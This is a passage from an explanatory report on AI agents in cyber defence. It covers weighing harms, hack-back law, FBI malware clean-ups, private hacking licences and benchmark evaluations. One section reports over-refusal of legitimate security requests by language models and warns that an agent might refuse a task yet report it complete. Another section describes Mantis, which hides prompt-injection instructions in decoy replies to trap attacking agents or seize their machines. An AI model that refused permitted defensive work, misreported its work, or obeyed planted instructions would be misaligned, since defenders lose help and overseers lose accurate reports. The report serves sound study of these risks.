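The company can compare the two actions without converting the harms into money. Suppose that an unchecked intruder would take everyone's details, and that each action reduces the expected number of people exposed in proportion to its effectiveness. Isolation then leads to an expected 300 exposures and 5,000 late payments, and blocking to 1,800 exposures and 500 late payments. Isolation therefore prevents 1,500 more exposures but causes 4,500 more late payments, or three for each exposure prevented. The company could ask some employees whether having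 their details stolen would be worse than three late paydays. If it would, isolation is the better action for the employees too, which reverses the earlier result.

The agent can't avoid the comparison. An agent that leaves privacy out of its score gives it a weight of zero, and one that refuses to risk a late payday puts punctual wages above everything else. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe a formal version of such a refusal, called lexicographic ordering, in which the designer ranks the objectives and the agent serves the first as well as it can before considering the second. Under this rule, the payroll agent isolates the server if the company's benefit comes first, but chooses blocking if limiting the employees' losses comes first.

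A strict order that put the employees first would also have an odd result, because the agent would spend any amount of the company's money to save them one more dollar. The objection to weights is more persuasive for harms such as deaths, which nobody can undo or repay. For those, a company can require a person's approval before the agent acts on anything on the company's version of the no-strike list, and use weights for the rest. That rule is also a ranking, since the company accepts whatever an intruder does while the agent waits, which on a hospital's network could include harm to patients.

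## Acting on systems that belong to others

All four of the payroll agent's options act on the company's own network. The agent could also act on the machine the attack comes from. Entering or altering someone else's system to stop an attack is called counter-intrusion, or hacking back, and is a crime in many countries even when the attack is real.

### Why the edge of the network matters

Suppose the agent traces the suspicious login to a machine elsewhere on the internet and has some way to disable it. There is a 60% chance of an intrusion. If there is one, suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent has found the machine the intruder is really using, and a 25% chance that the intruder owns it. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.) The chance of hitting the intruder's own machine is then:

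0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 12%

In the other 88% of cases, the agent would disable something that belongs to someone else. It might be a hijacked home router, a machine that merely shares the intruder's address, or the network of the hotel where the company's administrator is staying.

Disabling a machine the intruder is using would also add little benefit. Blocking unfamiliar addresses already averts 70% of the $600,000 that an intruder would cost the company and its employees. An intruder who loses one machine can usually switch to another, so suppose that disabling the first raises the share to 75%. The extra benefit is 0.6 × 0.05 × $600,000, or $18,000. The harm would cancel this out if the innocent owners lost about $20,000 each on average.

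The owner of a home router would probably lose far less than that, so a score that counted everyone's losses equally might still favour disabling the machine. But the agent can't tell what the machine does. The payroll company can map the services that depend on its own server, while it knows only the other machine's address, which might belong to a clinic's appointment system. The owner also never agreed to the risk and may never find out who caused the damage. These are reasons to keep counter-intrusion off the agent's list of actions, whatever its score.

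### From sharing information to disabling a machine

There are milder ways to act against an attacker outside the network. The table lists six steps, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Step | What happens | Whose system changes | Who else it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information | The defender tells other organisations or the police about the attack | Nobody's, until someone acts on the information | People wrongly listed as attackers |
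| Set a trap | The defender leaves a decoy on its own network for intruders to find | The defender's | Usually nobody, unless the trap reaches back into the visitor's machine |
| Ask a provider to act | A hosting company suspends the customer behind the attack | The provider's | Other people who use the suspended service |
| Seize a domain | A court gives someone else control of an internet name | The name's records | Everyone with an address under that name |
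| Remove malware remotely | Someone sends infected machines a command that deletes it | Mostly other victims' | The owners, if the command breaks something |
| Disable a machine | Someone stops it working | The attacker's or another victim's | The owner and everyone who relies on it |

Sharing information can do harm by spreading a false positive. If an agent automatically sends an address it has wrongly flagged to a thousand organisations that block whatever they receive, all of them will cut that address off.

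Asking a provider is often the best of the six. The provider knows who rents the machine and can usually suspend one customer without affecting the others. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe, applies the same idea to attackers who use AI agents. Those attackers need models, cloud computing, hosting and often payment services, and someone can cut them off at any of these suppliers. Csernatoni and Pawlak want governments to settle who has the legal authority to order this.

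A court order means that someone outside the company has looked at the plan first, though it doesn't guarantee a careful result, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains showed.

### What the law allows a company to do

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation by knowingly sending a program or command. Under the definitions quoted in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), damage is anything that corrupts data, programs or systems or makes them harder to use, and a protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including some computers abroad. The FBI treats a computer as protected if it is connected to the internet. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement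 and intelligence agencies, but it has no exception for a company defending itself. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a company might have the skill to break into an attacker's server, but its employees could go to federal prison for doing so.

A second US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expressly permits a company to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on someone else's with their written consent. The definition covers almost anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. It excludes a measure that destroys another party's system, makes it unusable, gives unauthorised access to it or substantially harms it, unless someone entitled to consent has agreed.

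The word "substantially" leaves room for side effects. A company that blocks an address at its own firewall may inconvenience a stranger and still meet the definition. But it doesn't allow small break-ins, because the permission covers only the company's own systems and those of people who have consented.

The 2015 act is in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension runs out on 11 December. According to the law firm Hunton, the act expired in September 2025 at the end of its original ten years, and Congress then revived it through a series of short extensions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has delayed a long-term renewal by insisting that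 it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the act lapsed again, companies would lose legal protection for sharing information and for some defensive measures. Hacking back would stay illegal, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no expiry date.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter in that it makes knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer's programs or data an offence even if it does no damage. Committing an unauthorised act is a more serious offence if the person intends it to impair a computer or is reckless about whether it will. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. Neither offence has a special defence for a victim pursuing an attacker.

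Japan has given new powers to the state rather than to companies. Its active cyber-defence legislation of 2025 lets specially designated police officers access and neutralise servers used in serious attacks. The prime minister can also order the armed forces to do this in response to especially sophisticated foreign attacks on important systems. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but officers can act first and notify it afterwards if there is no time. They must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The law comes into force in stages up to 2027.

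None of these laws makes an action's legality depend on the size of the harm. The payroll company can lawfully isolate its own server, although that costs its employees an expected $100,000. Breaking into a stranger's router would be a crime even if the stranger lost nothing. A legal check and an estimate of outside harm are therefore both needed, because neither can replace the other.

### What international law allows a state to do

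A state that suffers a cyber attack has options that a company lacks. Analysis of those options usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts and governments widely treat much of their content as law, although the articles are not a treaty.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is allowed as an answer to another state's earlier breach. It has to meet several conditions:

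- The target must be the state responsible for the breach, and the aim must be to make it comply, not to punish it.
- The injured state should first call on the other to stop. It should also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it can skip these last two steps if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake.
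- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- As far as possible, it should be reversible, so that normal relations can resume.

The first condition is difficult to meet online. Suppose hackers working for one state attack a second state's hospitals through a hijacked university server in a third. The second state may take countermeasures against the first once it has worked out who was behind the attack. But the attack doesn't cancel its duties to the third state, where the server is. If it takes countermeasures against an innocent state because its evidence is wrong, it has broken the law, even if the mistake was honest.

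Necessity is a separate and narrower justification. A state can rely on it against an uninvolved state, or before it knows who is responsible. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state can't rely on necessity if it helped to cause the danger. Disabling the university's server might qualify if patients were about to die and nobody at the university could be reached, but not if the hospitals could block the server's traffic instead.

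States also disagree about when they need a justification. France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain denies that there is a general rule against entering a foreign computer if doing so has no serious effects. According to the Tallinn Manual, companies can't take countermeasures of their own. If a state instructs a company to act for it, the state is responsible for what the company does.

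### Two court-approved clean-ups

US courts have several times let the FBI change computers belonging to victims. Two of these operations are well documented.

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs organisations' email, to plant web shells on thousands of servers. These small scripts let someone control a server remotely. After a month of public warnings, hundreds of US servers still had them. The FBI judged that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove them, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

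The second case involved PlugX, a program that a hacking group backed by the Chinese government used to steal files. French police had gained access to the server that controlled one version of it. Working with them, the FBI sent infected US computers a self-delete command built into the malware.

| | Exchange web shells (April 2021) | PlugX (August 2024 to January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cleaned | Hundreds of servers | About 4,258 computers and networks |
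| Court approval | A 14-day warrant | Nine warrants in succession |
| Tests beforehand | The FBI ran the command on its own server, where it affected no other files or services, and briefed an outside expert on the code | The FBI tested the command and found that it affected no legitimate files or functions and sent back no content |
| What the FBI left alone | The flaws in Exchange and any other malware | Everything on the computer except PlugX |
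| How owners were told | By email from the FBI, or through a provider that had their details | Through their internet providers, with public notices as well |

The figures come from the Justice Department's announcements of the Exchange operation and the later PlugX operation. In both, the FBI deleted only a known file or program and did not try to repair the machines, which limited both the damage a mistake could do and the benefit. An owner who never fixed Exchange could be hacked again the next day, and PlugX spreads through USB drives, so an infected drive could presumably bring it back.

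The FBI told the owners afterwards. In the Exchange case, the court papers allowed a delay of up to 30 days. In the PlugX case, the Justice Department asked in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application* to postpone notice until 11 January 2025, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in August could have waited more than four months to hear about it. The FBI's reason was that publicity would let the hackers change the malware before the clean-up was finished. That is a fair reason, but secrecy meant that no owner could object or warn the FBI about an unusual machine.

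The evidence that nothing broke is reasonable but comes mostly from the FBI. One test server can't reproduce the configurations of hundreds of others. The FBI also picked out US computers by their internet addresses, which, according to the affidavit, can show a location only "within limits". At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023, about ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. Home connections that change address may explain some of the gap, which is another reason not to treat an address as a machine.

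An agent's designers can copy the narrow command, the test and the notice to owners from these operations, but not easily their slow pace. The Exchange warrant came more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and the PlugX clean-up took over four months. Neither operation is evidence that a machine should make such decisions in seconds.

### Licensing private companies to hack back

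Supporters of private counter-intrusion usually want a licence, not a general right to retaliate. Their model is the letter of marque, which once authorised private ships to attack a government's enemies. According to a statement by Representative David Schweikert quoted in The National (2026), the US government has not issued one since the War of 1812, apart from an unusual wartime case involving a Goodyear blimp.

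There have been several recent US proposals:

- In August 2025, Schweikert introduced a bill to let the president license private hackers against foreign scam operations. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported that Congress had taken no action on it.
- In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. Senator Mike Lee's office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) names cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries as targets.
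- On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that goes further in practice, because it orders the government to set up a programme. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains that vetted companies would spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups under federal oversight.

The best argument for a licence is that the present arrangement leaves a lot of skill unused. Private companies run most of the internet's infrastructure and often see an attack before any government does. Many criminals live where US police can't arrest them, so disrupting their equipment may be the only way to penalise them. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, defended the programme by arguing that deterring cybercrime benefits all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking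 program, urges focus on security basics*).

According to Bloomberg Government, critics warn that letting many private groups pursue criminals could harm bystanders, including people the criminals have already hacked, and disrupt police investigations. Shutting down a criminal server may destroy evidence that would have identified its owner. The National notes that other countries could see US companies' operations as a breach of their sovereignty. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution.

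Supporters can reply that a licence is meant to deal with these dangers. Schweikert describes the commissions as limited and targeted. A government could approve every target, check it against open investigations, require a test like the FBI's and make companies carry insurance for the damage they do. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, predicts that Schweikert's bill won't pass as written but likes the idea of private hacking in some circumstances.

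That reply depends on the conditions, few of which are public. Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, reports that the memorandum gave few details. A memorandum also can't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so companies would presumably rely on the act's exception for government agencies, which doesn't mention contractors. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, finds that the programme raises novel questions for participants. One is whether they could be prosecuted abroad, since a US licence is no defence to a charge under British law. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that US-directed operations could put European companies in conflict with EU data-protection rules, or could run through those companies' equipment without their knowledge.

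The PlugX case suggests that governments can use a private company's skills without giving it the authority to act on other people's computers. Sekoia, a French security company, had found that the malware would delete itself on command. It then worked with the French police, while the FBI asked a US court for permission to clean computers in the United States. If governments did this more often and more quickly, they would achieve much of what supporters of licensing want. The case for a licence is strongest when no police force has time to pursue a company's attacker, because this approach would help that company less.

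### When an agent takes the decision

These debates mostly assume that a person chooses the target, but US policy is already moving past that. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*).

The law is harder to apply when no person makes the decision to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak observe that the rules on state responsibility are based on the assumption that humans control operations and that someone can trace the intent behind them to a state. If an agent picks a target by itself or exceeds its instructions, the state that deployed it remains responsible, but other states may struggle to prove what happened. In criminal law, US prosecutors may similarly have to show that someone intended the damage, and an operator could say that the agent chose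 the target. The UK offence also covers recklessness, so it would fit an operator who gave an agent the means to attack other people's machines and took the risk that it would do so.

Agents may also be worse at identifying attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals and to hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes generate. An attacker who plants evidence could direct an agent's counter-attack at a rival or a hospital. If both sides use agents, each might mistake the other's response for a new attack and retaliate before anyone notices. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* finds that current rules lack safeguards for autonomous defences with cross-border effects like these.

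The argument for letting agents act on other people's systems is speed. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that countermeasures may have to be partly automated if attacks come at machine speed, and they say that how to govern defensive agents is largely unexplored. But speed is a much better argument for acting inside one's own network than outside it. The payroll agent can revoke a session without identifying the intruder, and a mistake mainly inconveniences the organisation's own staff. Before disabling a machine abroad, the agent has to establish whose machine it is, who depends on it and which country's law applies, which takes time even if the software is fast.

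Some attacks are exceptions because they flood a network with so much traffic that the connection is already full before the firewall can block it. Even then, the defender's internet provider can usually discard the traffic earlier on its route, and the defender can arrange this with the provider in advance. For high-risk uses, Csernatoni and Pawlak want political approval and a documented risk assessment beforehand, which would rule out leaving the choice to an agent or its vendor.

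### Traps for attacking agents

Attackers' agents read text too, so a defender can try prompt injection on them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that does this. It runs decoy services, such as a fake file server and a fake login page, beside the real ones. When a visitor exploits a decoy's deliberate weakness, Mantis's reply includes hidden instructions that a language model will read but a person probably won't notice.

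Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis with two aims. One was to trap the attacking agent in an endless series of pointless tasks, wasting its time and its owner's money. The other was to trick the agent into giving the defender control of the machine it was running on. A test counted as a success only if the attack failed and the defender achieved its aim. Mantis succeeded in over 95% of tests against agents that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

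Those models are two years old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, though well-disguised planted text still sometimes misled the models in OpenSec. Pasquini and colleagues also ran every test in isolated environments or on machines set up for hacking practice, so no innocent visitor touched a decoy.

The two aims are technically similar but affect outside parties very differently. The defender serves the endless task from its own machine to an uninvited visitor, which probably fits the 2015 act's definition of a defensive measure. Taking over the attacker's machine does not fit, because the definition excludes unauthorised access to someone else's system. The attacker may also have hijacked that machine or rented it from a hosting company, in which case the defender has broken into another victim's computer or the provider's. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical difficulties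 of hacking back, so they ran only controlled experiments.

Mantis treats the use of a decoy as proof of bad intent, which is sensible when a visitor breaks through a login page. That inference is weaker for the fake file server, where the first trigger is an anonymous login. Public file servers have long invited anonymous logins, so a curious visitor or a researcher's scanning program could set off the trap. Wasting a scanner's time does little harm, but taking over its machine could do a great deal. Even the endless task can harm a bystander, because an attacker using a stolen account with an AI company may leave someone else to pay for the wasted computing.

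The payroll company could reasonably run a decoy that wastes an intruder's time, as long as the decoy never accesses the visitor's machine. The agent can immediately block the suspicious address at the company's own firewall and prepare a report for the address's hosting provider and the police. A staff member should read the report before it is sent, because there is still a 40% chance that nobody has broken in.

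## Testing the ranking

The payroll agent's ranking depends on estimates, such as the 60% chance of an intrusion and the 50% chance that isolating the server delays the wages. If one of them is badly wrong, the agent may pick the wrong action, so the company would want to find the error before a real payday. It can test the agent on recordings of old incidents, in a simulator, on a network built for exercises (a cyber range), or alongside its own staff during real incidents, listed here from least to most realistic.

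### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent reads the evidence from an old incident and says what it would do. Wang and colleagues tested models this way on read-only copies of compromised disks, so every model saw the same evidence. A replay can show whether an agent recognises an attack and which action it would choose, but not what that action would have done, because the recorded evidence doesn't change in response. For example, if the agent says it would have isolated the payroll server at two o'clock, the company can't learn from the old logs whether staff would have reconnected it before the bank's deadline, or what the intruder would have tried next.

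In March 2026, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, set out five rules for a larger test of this kind, called SOC-bench:

1. Base the test on an attack that really happened, and give the agent only the kinds of data that human responders have.
2. Give no hints about how the tasks depend on each other.
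3. Score the results, not the method.
4. Keep the flaws of real monitoring, such as late, false and missing alerts.
5. Don't tie the test to whatever AI techniques are popular now.

The paper's design is based on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The agent has to detect the attack, examine the damaged files, work out what data left the network, identify the attacker and recommend containment. The paper has no results yet.

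Colonial is a revealing choice because much of the harm to outsiders came from the response. The company shut down its own pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations in several states ran short of fuel. None of the five rules covers how to score such harm.

### The CAGE challenges

A simulator can react to what the agent does. Researchers most often use CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, in which attackers, defenders and ordinary users act on an abstract model of a network. Since 2021 The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, has used CybORG for four public contests called the CAGE challenges.

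The first two contests involved a small company network and the third a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The company network had 13 machines. The defender could choose among 54 actions in the first contest and 145 in the second, according to *Ask the Expert* (2026). Trained agents soon did well. A winning entry in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lost about 8 points in 100 steps against the more damaging of two attackers. With an intruder on the operational server, it would have lost 10 points in each step.

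The fourth contest, released in February 2024, is much harder. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military network in which five defending agents each protect a different part. Each security zone has 4 to 16 machines. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, which nobody defends, and always keeps a foothold there. Simulated users work on every machine. They sometimes set off false alerts and occasionally open a phishing email that lets the attacker in.

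The defenders can investigate a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious programs, restore a machine to a clean state, or block traffic between zones. Restoring takes five steps, during which nobody can use the machine. The team starts at zero and loses points when users can't work or the attacker does damage. The prices depend on the military mission under way:

| Event | Points lost before the missions | Points lost during mission A |
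|---|---|---|
| A user in operational zone A can't work | 1 | 10 |
| The attacker disrupts operational zone A | 1 | 10 |
| A user in the contractor's network can't reach a service | 5 | 0 |
| The attacker disrupts the contractor's network | 5 | 0 |

The contractor is the closest thing to an outside party in this scoring. Once a mission starts, an agent can cut the contractor off completely without losing any points for the disruption this causes the contractor.

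### What a CAGE score hides

The usual benchmarks for the fourth challenge are two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP scored −193.68 on the contest's leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert's developers report −129.53, both averaged over 100 games of 500 steps. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran both defenders, got nearly the same results (−191.34 and −131.34), and then analysed what made up the scores.

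The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a restoration, though the contest's published penalty tables omit this penalty. These deductions account for 41% of KEEP's losses and about four-fifths of the gap between the two defenders. H-MARL therefore leads mostly because it orders fewer restorations, and its lead would be much smaller if the simulator's designers had chosen not to penalise them.

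The scores also depend on one scripted attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote another with the same abilities that concentrated on taking control of machines and disrupting them. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against this one. The scores also vary by chance. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 15 points over the same 100 games, while less than 5 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

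If a defender is still busy with one action, CybORG silently discards the next, but it still applies the penalty for a discarded restoration. Rice and colleagues discovered this when they added a supervising rule that told the trained agents which machines to restore. Under the harsher attacker, KEEP carried out only about 60% of these orders and H-MARL 36%. From the scores alone, the supervisor seemed to make H-MARL 24 points worse in the standard contest, but that harm disappeared when it waited for an agent to be free before giving an order.

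### Language models against trained agents

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had a team of language-model agents play the fourth challenge against several attackers. The team ran on GPT-4o-mini and had an average score of −2,547. A team trained with KEEP's method averaged −493 and ran about 104 times faster. The language models did worse than no defence against an attacker that targeted critical services.

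The comparison favoured the trained agents, whose training used the scoring formula. The language models weren't told there was one. Their instructions also left out the option to wait while an action was in progress, so CybORG presumably discarded some of their orders. Each experiment covered just two games, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then. The result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

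The language-model agents showed a kind of restraint that the score can't properly reward. Castro and colleagues found that an agent running on o3-mini avoided restoring machines and preferred decoys and investigation, perhaps because its instructions warned that restoring would interrupt users. It also misread messages from its teammates.

Speed is still a reason to combine language models with trained agents. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model took about 3.7 seconds per answer, while a trained agent took milliseconds. That study used the language model to help train the faster agent. *Ask the Expert* (October 2026) does the same with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but consults it only once every ten training rounds.

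### From the simulator to a real network

An agent that does well in a simulator may fail on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why, and divides the gap between simulator and real network into two parts.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including its users and attackers. Without realistic users, an agent can learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop everyone's work, because the disruption doesn't show up in training. With only one scripted attacker, it may learn that attacker's behaviour instead of how to defend a network.

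The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network into a model that an agent can learn from. Some simulators let the agent see for certain that a machine is compromised, which no real sensor can do reliably. In many, the attacker and defender take turns, although a real intruder doesn't wait. Designers also have to reduce the goal to one number, so an average score shows only how well the agent did by that measure. Hicks and colleagues want testers to report what happened on the network as well, such as which machines were attacked and where the defender acted most.

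Researchers have had some success in closing the gap between simulators and real networks. A British defence programme moved an agent from a simulator to a system with real machines, but this took a great deal of engineering. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) describes moving trained agents between simulators, but calls the step to a network of working machines an open challenge.

### Two-hour attacks on a Swedish cyber range

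A cyber range has real operating systems and real alerts, and its commands sometimes fail. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes one of the largest tests of this kind. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency built a network of 37 virtual machines for an imaginary organisation that manages maintenance, spare parts and salaries.

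An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break into the network. In its "Guided" setting, it followed the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it moved around the network more and took over more machines. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other computers, though the researchers left the staff out of some sessions for comparison.

The defender looked for new alerts every 30 seconds. Besides waiting, it could only switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The study compared five defenders:

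- one that did nothing;
- a simple rule that acted on any machine with an alert;
- an agent trained in a simulator with perfect alerts;
- the same kind of agent, trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones;
- five people with experience of reading logs, who played one session each.

The results come from 134 sessions, about 30 for each automated defender.

Using the study's 1-to-5 ratings for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), the cost of each 30-second step was:

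cost = Σ (C + I) for machines the attacker controls + Σ A for machines switched off + ½ Σ A for machines with blocked traffic

The payroll server, for example, was rated 2, 5 and 5. It cost 7 points per step in the attacker's hands, 5 switched off and 2.5 blocked. The final score is the total over the two hours with a minus sign in front, so scores closer to zero are better. These are the averages with simulated staff present:

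| Defender | Guided: score | Attack cost | Outage cost | Exploratory: score | Attack cost | Outage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **−2,883** | 2,883 | 0 | −10,875 | 10,875 | 0 |
| People | −2,956 | 2,141 | 815 | **−2,875** | 1,806 | 1,069 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | −5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 | −8,597 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Simple rule | −9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 | −12,157 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
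| Agent trained on perfect alerts | −13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 | −14,270 | 1,815 | 12,456 |

The people did best overall. Doing nothing beat them by only 73 points against the Guided attacker, which is effectively a tie because the three people who faced it scored between −2,372 and −3,497. Five people are too few to represent human responders in general, but their advantage over the software is too large to dismiss, especially against the Exploratory attacker.

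### Why doing nothing could win

The Guided attacker took over few machines, so there was little damage to prevent, and every response carried a penalty. Switching off the payroll server loses 5 points per step for certain and saves 7 if the attacker would otherwise have controlled it. Ignoring where the attacker might go next, this is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the server is above 5/7, or about 71%. Switching off the file server, which was rated 2, 2 and 4, loses exactly as many points as letting the attacker control it, so the only reason to do so is to protect other machines.

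False alarms made this worse. With simulated staff at work, each kind of attack sign the system watched for appeared falsely in 3.3% of steps on average, compared with 1.7% without staff. If these errors were independent, a given kind of sign would have a 98% chance of appearing falsely at least once in an hour. A defender that acts on every sign will therefore soon switch off healthy machines.

The simple rule's outage cost against the Guided attacker rose from 3,790 without staff to 8,046 with them. Its attack cost also rose, from 931 to 1,479, possibly because the attacker gained time while the rule was responding to false alerts. The people's outage cost was 815 points, less than the 1,200 for keeping a single top-rated machine off for two hours.

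Training with false alerts made a large difference. In every condition, the agent trained with them did better than the simple rule, which in turn did better than the agent trained on perfect alerts. The agent trained with false alerts waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the other agent. This is probably the study's most useful result for a designer, because false alerts are easy to add to a simulator.

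The order of the defenders also depends on how heavily outages are weighted against attacks. If only harm from the attack counted, the order against the Guided attacker would reverse completely, with the agent trained on perfect alerts first and doing nothing last. Doing nothing would always rank first if only outages counted.

The researchers report that attack costs would have to be about 30% higher for any automated defender to be worth using against the Guided attacker. The average scores support roughly that figure for sessions without staff, but they imply that with staff present, attack costs would have to be about 3.4 times as high before the best trained agent beat doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, the same agent would still beat doing nothing if attack costs were almost 30% lower.

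The researchers also published a list of mishaps, several of which a simulator would have hidden:

- Simulated staff turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off.
- An early version of the block also cut off the machine's own alerts, which blinded the defender.
- Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the defender assumed they had worked.
- For a while Lore was broken and hardly attacked, and the defenders got the credit. The researchers noticed only when they compared them with doing nothing.

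They conclude that the approach is still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because false alerts affect it so strongly.

Even this test leaves harm to outside parties out of its cost. The simulated staff belong to the organisation, and they matter mainly because they set off alerts. An hour without the payroll server adds the same amount to the cost whether or not anyone is waiting for wages. An hour without one receptionist's computer also adds that amount, because both machines have an availability rating of 5.

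### Running beside human responders

The most realistic test, short of letting the agent act, is to run it on the company's own network. The agent receives live alerts and records what it would do, while staff respond as usual. Comparing its records with the staff's responses shows how often the agent would have acted on harmless events, and how much sooner than the staff it would have acted on real attacks.

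Testing the agent without letting it act can also reveal some potential harm to third parties. Whenever the agent would have isolated a server, the company can check who was connected to it at the time and which payments were pending, then count the people a mistaken isolation would have affected.

Because the agent's choices have no effect in this test, nobody learns whether its action would have stopped the intruder or how the intruder would have reacted. When the agent and the staff disagree, the staff may be wrong, so somebody has to investigate those cases afterwards.

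Serious alerts are also rare in any one company. An agent that wrongly isolates a server once per 100 alerts has a 5% chance of handling 300 alerts without a mistake. At one serious alert a week, 300 alerts take nearly six years, and only a few will fall on a payday. The company will therefore need a cyber range to create the dangerous cases, and can use the live trial to check how common false alarms are on its own network.

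Some designs may not have results from live use for a long time. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

### Models that refuse to help

An agent can also fail because its language model refuses a task. Developers train models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and a defender who examines malicious software asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

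In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's defences, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 18.9% of requests for help with incident response and none of the requests to analyse logs.

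Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% for the rest. It reached 50% when a request also contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers make them too. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall could come from asking again.

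These rates probably overstate the problem today, because the three models date from 2024 and the count of refusals includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional. But refusals still hindered defenders in 2026. In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to the disclosure, the staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

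Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that defenders can't have "tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident. His company has an interest in open models, and a model that helps anyone who claims to be a defender will also help attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers ignore what people say about their intentions and judge each request by its content, weighing how much it could help an attack against how much it would help a defence. That would probably let a model explain malware it has found without letting it write a better version.

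For the payroll company, a refusal is dangerous mainly because it can look like caution. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but an agent may stop, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could report the task as complete. Barnes found that models lacked restraint more than they lacked the ability to detect attacks, but a test that rewards only restraint would give full marks to a model that refused to act. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and check that the agent passes each refused case to a person or a fixed playbook.

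### A test that counts outside parties

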